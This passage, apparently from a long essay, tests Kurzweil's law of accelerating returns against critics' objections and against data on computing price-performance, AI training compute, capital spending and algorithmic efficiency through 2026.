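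The charts of computing don't depend on anyone's memory, so critics need other arguments against them. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the popular versions of Moore's law had not been valid in the preceding decades. In a 2003 paper, Tuomi examined Kurzweil's use of the evidence and denied that semiconductors had followed an exponential trend.

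Tuomi had good reason to complain about how people quote Moore's law. As Modis recounts, Moore first gave a doubling time of one year and raised it to two in 1975, while the Intel executive David House put it at 18 months. Over 30 years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of about a million, compared with about 33,000 if it doubles every two years. The law is also hard to refute if people can restate it after the fact.

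Kurzweil replied in 2003 with industry figures for several measures, including memory prices, transistor prices and processor speed. He argued that they had improved exponentially even though their doubling times differed. His argument is stronger than Tuomi's, because growth that doubles every two years is just as exponential as growth that doubles every 18 months, and the long record of transistor counts supports him. Tuomi's objection weakens Kurzweil's case, but it succeeds only against careless versions of Moore's law.

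It does more damage to the "double" exponential. If the doubling time for transistors on a chip went from one year to two, growth slowed, whereas Kurzweil's formula needs it to speed up. Modis adds that Kurzweil saw the extra acceleration only when he divided performance by price. Division alone can't create it. If performance grows as e^(at) and price falls as e^(−bt), the ratio is

e^(at) / e^(−bt) = e^((a+b)t)

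which is faster but still a plain exponential. To get a doubling time that shrinks, at least one of the two rates must itself increase, and Modis thinks that both will eventually flatten. Kurzweil's own later chart, with its steady doubling time, has quietly conceded the point.

Modis also objects to the way Kurzweil judges his fits. Many of Kurzweil's charts show a correlation statistic, R², but a value close to 1 doesn't prove that growth is exponential, because a gently bending curve can also score close to 1. Kurzweil had presented the output of the American economy as exponential, but Modis found that a logistic curve left about a third as much error by a stricter measure. His criticism of the statistics is fair, but it would be unwise to read much into the logistic curve itself, given how his ceilings have fared.

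### The technologies that stalled

The choice of which technologies to chart can also be selective. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, raises this in *The Singularity Is Far*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Aaronson doesn't rule out superintelligent AI within a century, but thinks it less likely than many enthusiasts suppose, and points to fields such as transport where progress has slowed. Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976 and retired in 2003, and no airliner has matched its speed since.

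Flying has become much safer and cheaper, and airlines gave up supersonic flight because it was unprofitable, so a defender of Kurzweil's law might argue that speed is the wrong measure. But the freedom to change the measure is part of the problem, because someone looking for an exponential in transport can try speed, then cost, then deaths per mile, and report the one that fits.

In his 2024 book Kurzweil states the law for information technologies only, so the lack of progress in aircraft no longer contradicts it. But if he excludes aircraft as irrelevant, he can't count fire, the wheel and the Cambrian explosion as evidence. Aaronson's objection succeeds against the original law, which covered all of technology, but it has little force against the narrower one, beyond a reminder that rapid progress in one field needn't spread to the rest.

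### An exponential has no knee

Kurzweil often says that we are approaching the "knee of the curve", the point at which exponential growth becomes explosive. No such point exists. Moving along an exponential by a time s only multiplies it by a constant:

e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) · e^(kt)

Every stretch of an exponential curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch. Modis drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. On a logarithmic axis, the knee disappears.

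In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agrees that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" mathematically, but says he is referring to its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve had the same shape, but the consequences were far greater.

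The example is sound, but its knee is the number of people a network needs before businesses and families find it useful, and you can't read that number off the growth curve. To say that AI or computing is about to become explosive, Kurzweil needs separate evidence about the level at which it transforms society. The objection rules out a knee in the charts themselves but leaves open whether such a level exists.

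Modis argues against Kurzweil's projections using the "knee" of a growth curve, the point where growth begins to have a serious impact. He looks at world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and finds that their knees came at between 3% and 28% of the final ceiling. If the same range applies to computing and it is now at its knee, it has less than a hundredfold of growth left, far less than Kurzweil expects. But three cases are too few for a general rule, Modis places the knees by eye, and his figure for Moore's law assumes that it was about to end, which is what he needed to show.

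### From one S-curve to the next

Four computing technologies have already stalled and been replaced, so Kurzweil infers that something will replace the flat integrated circuit too. This is his strongest historical argument, and it doesn't depend on milestones or on a knee in the curve.

The record of four successful replacements favours Kurzweil. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to reason from a short record when nothing else is known, gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in a row. After four successes, the chance that the next replacement succeeds is 5/6, and the chance that the next two both succeed is 5/7. One or two more replacements might well be enough to reach 2045.

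The figures are too generous, however, because computing attracts attention precisely because new technologies kept replacing old ones. Long-distance travel passed from horses to railways to propeller aircraft to jets, and in 1965 an enthusiast could have made the same argument about speed. Lanier imagines a dinosaur, the "Kurzweilosaurus", predicting that dinosaurs' descendants would grow tall enough to touch the moon. A fair estimate would include the chains of replacement that broke as well as computing's, which has so far held.

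Modis adds that a chain of S-curves can itself level off. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together formed one larger S-curve. In his model, technologies replace each other faster as the larger curve nears its ceiling, because each has less left to add. Kurzweil sees faster replacement as a sign of acceleration. Measuring how much each new technology improves on the last would settle the disagreement. Kurzweil is right if the gains hold up as the intervals between technologies shorten, and Modis is right if the gains shrink as well.

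Kurzweil supports the historical pattern with an argument about physical limits. He told Drum and Kelly that a trend is worth extending only after checking that it won't saturate, which is why he spends so much of the book on the physical limits of computation and on candidate technologies such as three-dimensional circuits. This is the right kind of argument, and it answers critics who say he only extrapolates from past trends. But it shows only that much faster computers are possible, not that engineers will build them as quickly as his predicted dates require.

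## Has computing power grown as he projected, and what drives it?

If much faster computers are physically possible, Kurzweil's dates depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Its price has kept falling exponentially, but more slowly than he projected. The amount of computing used to train AI models has grown several times faster than the price has fallen, mainly because companies spend far more on each new model.

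### How fast has computing become cheaper?

The longest independent record is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected the prices and speeds of 253 computing devices and compared them with arithmetic by hand. In his index, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. No single test suits both a mechanical calculator and a modern processor, so he linked several. He used addition speed for the early machines, a formula that includes memory for those built between the 1940s and about 1975, and standard test programs after that.

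Errors could build up along such a chain, so he checked the result by having a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. In this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The linked index gave 410 billion, which is very close for a comparison on this scale.

By 2006, computation cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost by hand, adjusted for inflation, and nearly all of the fall came after 1944. The table converts Nordhaus's rates of decline into doubling times for price-performance. The last column shows the doubling time from Kurzweil's 2001 formula at the midpoint of each period.

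| Period | Measured by | Measured doubling time | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Nordhaus | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | Nordhaus | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | Nordhaus | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | Nordhaus | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | Nordhaus | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2023–2025, AI chips only | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

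Kurzweil had the pace about right for the years when he was writing. He was also partly right that growth had accelerated, since costs fell much faster after 1985 than before. But Nordhaus's figures show two jumps, around 1945 and 1985, with a slowdown between them, while the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula shrinks smoothly. The price-performance of Kurzweil's 49 machines doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, but Nordhaus, with about five times as many devices, found almost no fall in cost before 1945.

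Growth has been slower since then. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), which accounts for new types of chip and cloud computing, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though less so since the mid-2010s. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the price-performance of the best-value hardware doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017. Price-performance improved faster for the graphics processors used for machine learning, doubling every 2.1 years according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*.

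Epoch AI's newest series divides the total peak speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the 90% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier. The pace looks much the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing, which means it doubled about every 1.7 years.

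Price-performance is therefore still growing exponentially, but not faster than exponentially. A defender of Kurzweil could reply that a short period may only show one technology's S-curve flattening. Growth could pick up again, as it did after slowing in 1975–1985, but the present slowdown has lasted at least a decade, and the chips that now dominate AI are still integrated circuits.

It also counts against a second derivation that Kurzweil gave for his double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he proposes that knowledge, W, has a network effect, so that each piece becomes more useful as the total grows:

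rate of growth of W = W + W · ln W

Under this equation, the doubling time keeps shrinking even if spending on computers stays level. But measured doubling times have lengthened since 2006, even though spending rose enormously.

### What did 1,000 dollars buy in 2023?

In 2001 Kurzweil projected that 1,000 dollars would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, around 2023. The 2005 appendix keeps the date but halves the estimate to 10¹⁶.

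Epoch AI measures chips in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A dollar spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second. AI programs can often make do with 8-bit numbers, so counting each 8-bit operation as one calculation gives, for 1,000 dollars,

5.6 × 10¹¹ ÷ 8 × 1,000 = 7 × 10¹³ calculations per second

This is about 290 times less than Kurzweil projected in 2001 and 140 times less than he projected in 2005. Correcting for inflation would almost halve the gap, because his dollars were worth more than 2025 dollars. But the comparison favors him in other ways, because it uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach, and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer.

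In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil assumed that computers after 2000 would mostly run neural networks, on circuits that did this at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors. AI chips are circuits of this kind, so the comparison with his projection already allows for the saving.

Kurzweil's later figures also fall short of his projection. He reported an 11,200-fold gain from 2005 to 2023, about a twentieth of the roughly 220,000-fold gain that his 2001 formula implies.

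By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ requires another 6.8 doublings, which would take until about 2037 at the current pace. Kurzweil thought a hundredfold error would delay his dates by only about six years, but at the pace Epoch AI measured, it would delay them by nearly twelve years.

But this delay matters less for AI than it seems to, because Kurzweil calculated what one person could afford, whereas developers could buy more chips. In early 2023, the capacity he expected for 1,000 dollars cost about 290,000 dollars, which is a lot for a household and very little for a company that builds leading AI models.

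### How much of the growth is money?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The estimate is based on models that were among the five largest when they were released, and the growth over the whole period comes to a factor of about 10,000. Data are sparse after early 2025 because developers disclose little about their newest models, so a recent change of pace could be hard to detect. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4.

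The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing one rate by the other shows how much cheaper each operation became:

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

Each dollar thus bought about 43% more training compute every year, close to the 49% a year that Epoch AI calculated separately from chip sales. Over six years, the two factors multiply to

3.5⁶ × 1.43⁶ ≈ 1,840 × 8.5 ≈ 15,600

Higher spending multiplied training compute by 1,840, and cheaper computation multiplied it by 8.5. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up, spending accounts for 78% of the growth. If spending had stayed level, training compute would have doubled about every two years instead of every five months.

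Spending may not always have grown so fast. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Most of the money went on chips and staff, and only 2–6% went on energy.

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 by its physical causes. Each year chips became 1.41 times faster, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long:

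1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

The combined growth from faster chips, more chips and longer training falls a little short of the 4.2-fold annual growth in the same data, because some models lack a figure for one of the three. Faster chips accounted for about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer training 33%. More chips and longer runs both cost money, so by this breakdown too, most of the growth came from spending.

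Training runs can't keep getting longer, however, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose that these improve at a combined rate g, and that a run uses whatever was available when it began. For a fixed finishing date, a run of length L then achieves an amount proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year and that chip price-performance improves 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year. The best length is therefore about 0.7 years. Epoch AI puts it at 8.6 months and expects leading training runs to reach it around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster just to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

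### How near is the limit on spending?

In Kurzweil's model, spending on computers grows exponentially, but he doesn't say what happens when that spending becomes so large a share of the economy that it can grow only as fast as the economy does.

Capital spending (money for lasting assets such as data centres) is already straining the companies paying for it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

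Epoch AI found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle had grown by 70% a year since 2023, while the cash their businesses generated had grown by only 23%. It correctly projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis in which the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and generated $542.9 billion. The last time they had spent more than they generated was in 2011.

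Investors have started to object. Meta's shares fell in October after results that had at first looked strong, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. The rating agency S&P expects six large spenders to have negative cash flow after investment in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

The investment has not necessarily failed, because companies pay for a data centre at the start, earn the money back over many years, and can borrow in the meantime. Demand is also strong. 王 reports that third-quarter cloud revenue rose by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. But borrowing can't close a gap that widens every year, so either revenue has to grow much faster or spending growth has to slow.

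Analysts expect growth in data-centre spending to slow. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a consensus forecast that the largest operators will spend $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Such forecasts can be too low. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count raised their spending plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and July.

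If spending does level off, much of the growth in computing capacity will go with it. At present,

1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

where 1.70 is the annual growth in spending and 1.49 the annual improvement in what a dollar buys. The result matches the rate at which Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown since 2024. With flat spending, only the factor of 1.49 would remain.

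Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. If that spending kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 5%, it would reach 10% of output in about five years and all of it in under ten. The trend in training costs would have to end even sooner. If it continued, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $920 billion in six years, nearly as much as the world now spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

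Leading developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, used 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year.

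Anthropic has kept up this pace so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown threefold a year.

Epoch AI writes on its dashboard that current trends in training compute and cost are likely to continue through 2030, but in its essay on the leading developers it allows for a slowdown around 2029. Given how quickly cash has run short, I think the 70% annual growth in spending is more likely to slow around 2029 than to last through 2030.

 

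Kurzweil would answer that the economy will speed up. In the 2005 appendix he writes that exponential growth in technology makes the economy grow exponentially too. Epoch AI agrees that only an economic transformation could sustain the current growth in computing. But the world economy normally grows by a few per cent a year, so AI would have to raise that rate many times over within a few years.

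### Chips, power and memory

Spending more adds computing power only if suppliers can deliver it. Quarterly additions of AI capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The largest data centres have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard measure. Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the next doubling will take closer to eleven months. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so an unexpected larger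 one is unlikely before then.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but new supply takes years to arrange. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compared the demand to that of New York state. The power used by OpenAI's data centres alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year even though chips are becoming more energy-efficient. Five more years of tripling would take it to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

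Memory is also a bottleneck, because a fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly. In Epoch AI's older hardware series, processing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and access speed each doubled about every four. Supply is tight too. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies found the three remaining global suppliers of memory chips had gained unprecedented power over prices.

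Hardware designers have found ways around part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

Shortages also push up the price of computing. By May 2026, renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. For renters, an increase of that size cancels about two thirds of a typical year's improvement in price-performance. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, so it does not include this rise.

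Earlier warnings of a limit came too soon, or at least gave the wrong reason. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, expected AI to run into limits on computing "quite soon" because Moore's law was slowing. AI computing capacity has since grown many times over because companies bought far more chips. Hartmann's point about limited resources applies better to spending on chips than to progress in transistors.

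### Is fast growth in computing good news for AI?

In a guest post for AI Impacts, revised in February 2019, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that rapid growth in training compute could equally suggest that powerful AI will arrive later, though most people take it as a sign that it will arrive sooner. OpenAI had just shown that the compute used by the largest AI projects was doubling about every three months, faster than most people had realised. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if that improvement had taken more compute than they had thought, each unit of compute had achieved less.

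Suppose observers believed that compute had risen tenfold over some period, when it had really risen a thousandfold. That is three tenfold increases, so each produced only a third of the progress they had credited to one. Faster growth is also harder to sustain. Garfinkel concluded that progress might slow before long, while AI was still disappointing. He noted that people usually interpret rising research budgets this way in other fields, such as drug development, where spending has grown exponentially but the flow of new drugs has not.

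Garfinkel also wrote that to support the optimistic reading, someone would have to estimate how much computing power a human-level system needs, show that developers will reach that amount before growth stops, and show that having it is nearly enough to build the system. Faster growth would then bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Kurzweil argues this way, using the human brain's computing power as the amount needed. Garfinkel thought it very hard to make all three steps convincing.

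His argument about returns is sound if computing is the main source of progress. But Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024, without a matching increase in the growth rate of training compute, so new methods can raise the return on computing. The slowdown also did not come as early as he suggested. Training compute has grown more slowly than OpenAI's figures implied, but it has still doubled about every five months for years.

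How much growth remains therefore matters most for thresholds that developers haven't yet reached. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it will rise by a factor of 625. If spending and the length of training runs stay level, better chips alone will raise it about fivefold over the same period. A system that needs ten times today's training compute would arrive within two years on the first path and in about six years on the second.

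## Do AI algorithms improve at an exponential rate?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a system that would take ten times today's training compute to build may take much less in a few years. Critics of Kurzweil long doubted that such gains add up to a trend, saying that software had no equivalent of Moore's law. In 2000 Lanier argued that software followed a reverse Moore's law, with programs becoming slower and more bloated as processors became faster.

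By most of the available measurements, AI software has improved at least as fast as chips. It's much harder to tell whether the improvement is exponential, partly because the best-known study assumed it was.

### Measuring an algorithm by the compute it saves

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance, find the least training compute that reached it in successive years, and see how fast that amount falls. If it falls by a factor of F over m months, then

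halving time = m / log₂ F

AlexNet, a program that in 2012 made neural networks the leading method for recognising objects in photographs, provides an example. At OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much compute later networks needed to match it. By 2019 the answer was 44 times less, so

84 / log₂ 44 = 84 / 5.46 ≈ 15 months

This is close to the 16-month doubling time that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) takes from Hernandez and Brown's work. At one doubling every two years, chips would have improved about elevenfold over the same period. Hernandez and Brown also said that efficiency doubling only every five years would count as a slowdown.

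Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered a wider range of software: game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, logic puzzles, industrial planning problems and machine learning. Grace found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. The rates of improvement varied a lot. Some planning algorithms doubled in speed every year, while programs for logic puzzles gained 5–15% a year in competitions.

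*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for language models. It uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, which measure how well models predicted the words in two standard collections of text. Few models had the same score, so the paper fits an equation that relates performance to a model's size, its training data and the year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did.

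Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has since criticised it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study's equation assumes that efficiency grows exponentially, so the study estimates the growth rate but doesn't test whether the growth is exponential. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that the second assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

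### Newer estimates

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly show faster progress, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models, not training them. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms.

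*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale and finds a gain of about sixfold a year. Ho's own best guess for all stages of training is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each of several capability levels.

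| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute to predict text equally well, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Computation to run open models at a fixed score | 3× | 8 months |
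| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed score across benchmarks | 6× | 5 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Training compute, all stages | 10× | 4 months |
| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with earlier models | 60× | 2 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three sources agree on halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one measured training, another measured the cost of running models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The range in the table better reflects the uncertainty.

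### Which inventions produced the gain?

If algorithms became thousands of times more efficient in a decade, we should be able to name the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by training small language models with and without particular improvements and comparing the compute needed to reach the same error.

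Most of the improvements raised efficiency surprisingly little, usually by less than a factor of two each. Their gains also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older models, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for untested improvements added, the explained gain at this small scale was less than a hundredfold, while the figures of Ho and colleagues imply a gain of about 22,000-fold.

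Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of compute. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which processed text one word at a time. The transformer, introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage at once, and nearly every large language model now uses it. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

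Gundlach and colleagues found one other change of this kind. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting the balance, known as Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, saves more compute in larger training runs. Extrapolated to the compute of a leading model in 2023, the gains since 2012 are

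352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. The same inventions therefore give very different rates of progress depending on the size of the training run. The figures below for the smallest and largest runs come from the study, and the middle one comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later essay by the study's lead author, Gundlach.

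| Training compute (operations) | Efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 20× | 31 months |
| 10¹⁸ | 155× | 18 months |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360× | 11 months |

The large totals are uncertain. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, whereas leading models have many billions, and Ho criticizes the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a total of 6,930, apparently from an earlier version of the study. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' slopes by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. But the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

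The study may understate how much the gains from better algorithms grow with compute. It treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two experiments in which the models' advantage grew with compute, reaching sevenfold in one and twentyfold in the other.

### How one invention can look like an exponential

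A gain that grows with scale turns into a smooth exponential if compute itself is growing exponentially. The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues show how. Each design has an error that falls towards a floor as training compute, C, increases. The part above the floor shrinks as

LSTM: C^(−0.067)

transformer: C^(−0.093)

To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Dividing this by C gives the transformer's advantage:

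gain ∝ C^0.39

Ten times more compute thus multiplies the advantage by about 2.5. Now let compute grow exponentially at a rate k, so that C = C₀ · e^(kt). Then

gain ∝ e^(0.39kt)

The gain rises exponentially with time even if nobody invents anything after the transformer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as the study assumes, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, a year. Gundlach and colleagues report a similar figure, 63% a year, for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers measured against an LSTM. When the same series is measured against an ordinary transformer, its advantage stays at twofold. An exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency can therefore depend on using an old design as the baseline.

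This kind of progress slows if growth in compute slows. If developers stopped raising their spending, and training compute grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, by 49% a year, the transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of 1.49^0.39 a year, or about 17%. Its halving time would lengthen from 15 months to about four and a half years, even though the algorithms were the same.

This is a problem for forecasts that multiply the two trends. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms into "effective compute" that grows tenfold a year, and treats algorithmic efficiency as a separate, steady exponential. In the example above, effective compute grows about sevenfold a year while spending rises. When spending levels off, growth falls to 1.7-fold a year, rather than the 2.6-fold it would be if algorithms improved independently of compute.

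Forethought points out that scale-dependence also makes the past a worse guide to the future, which could help either side. With larger computers, researchers may discover methods that look useless on small ones, and the benefits of such methods become more obvious as compute increases. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM. But this argument also requires that someone keep building larger computers, or at least that unexplored methods remain at the present scale.

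### Is there a Moore's law for AI software?

A fair test of the old objection has to hold compute fixed, so that growth in computing power isn't counted as progress in software. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to doing this. Since 2024, contestants have tried to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the organisers publish the details of every record.

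Gundlach compared the records with a baseline modelled on GPT-2 and estimated that the compute needed had fallen 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, halving about every 17 months. None of the winning changes clearly depended on scale. The contest implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the earlier experiments predicted only 2.9-fold, so those experiments probably missed some inventions. The contest is biased towards overstating the gain, because people who optimise for one target find tricks that work only there. Its founder expects some of the tricks to fail on larger models.

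Even allowing for this bias, AI software has roughly kept up with Moore's law at a fixed scale, so the objection fails for AI. Lanier's complaint about bloated programs may still be right for word processors, which are not trained to reach a fixed error.

But keeping up with Moore's law for seven years doesn't show that the growth is exponential. The 1.6-fold rate is an average, and Gundlach notes that records have recently fallen faster. Over a longer period, Gundlach and colleagues see rare large jumps with small refinements in between. If the next jump takes twice as long to arrive as the transformer did, a trend fitted to the past decade will be badly wrong.

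### Better data

Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models with the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same years. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold.

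Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but their estimate for improving both together is only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains overlap, as they did in Gundlach's experiments.

The experiment used very small models, which benefit most from carefully chosen text. Large models can learn from mediocre text too, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. Most of the newer collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. Developers can add text written by AI models, but Patel and Han didn't test whether this works as well.

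They also warn against concluding that research on methods hardly mattered. Much of that research went into keeping very large training runs stable and fitting them into memory. A technique that allows a run a thousand times larger may save no compute on a small one, so it scores nothing on a measure of compute saved.

### Later training and new abilities

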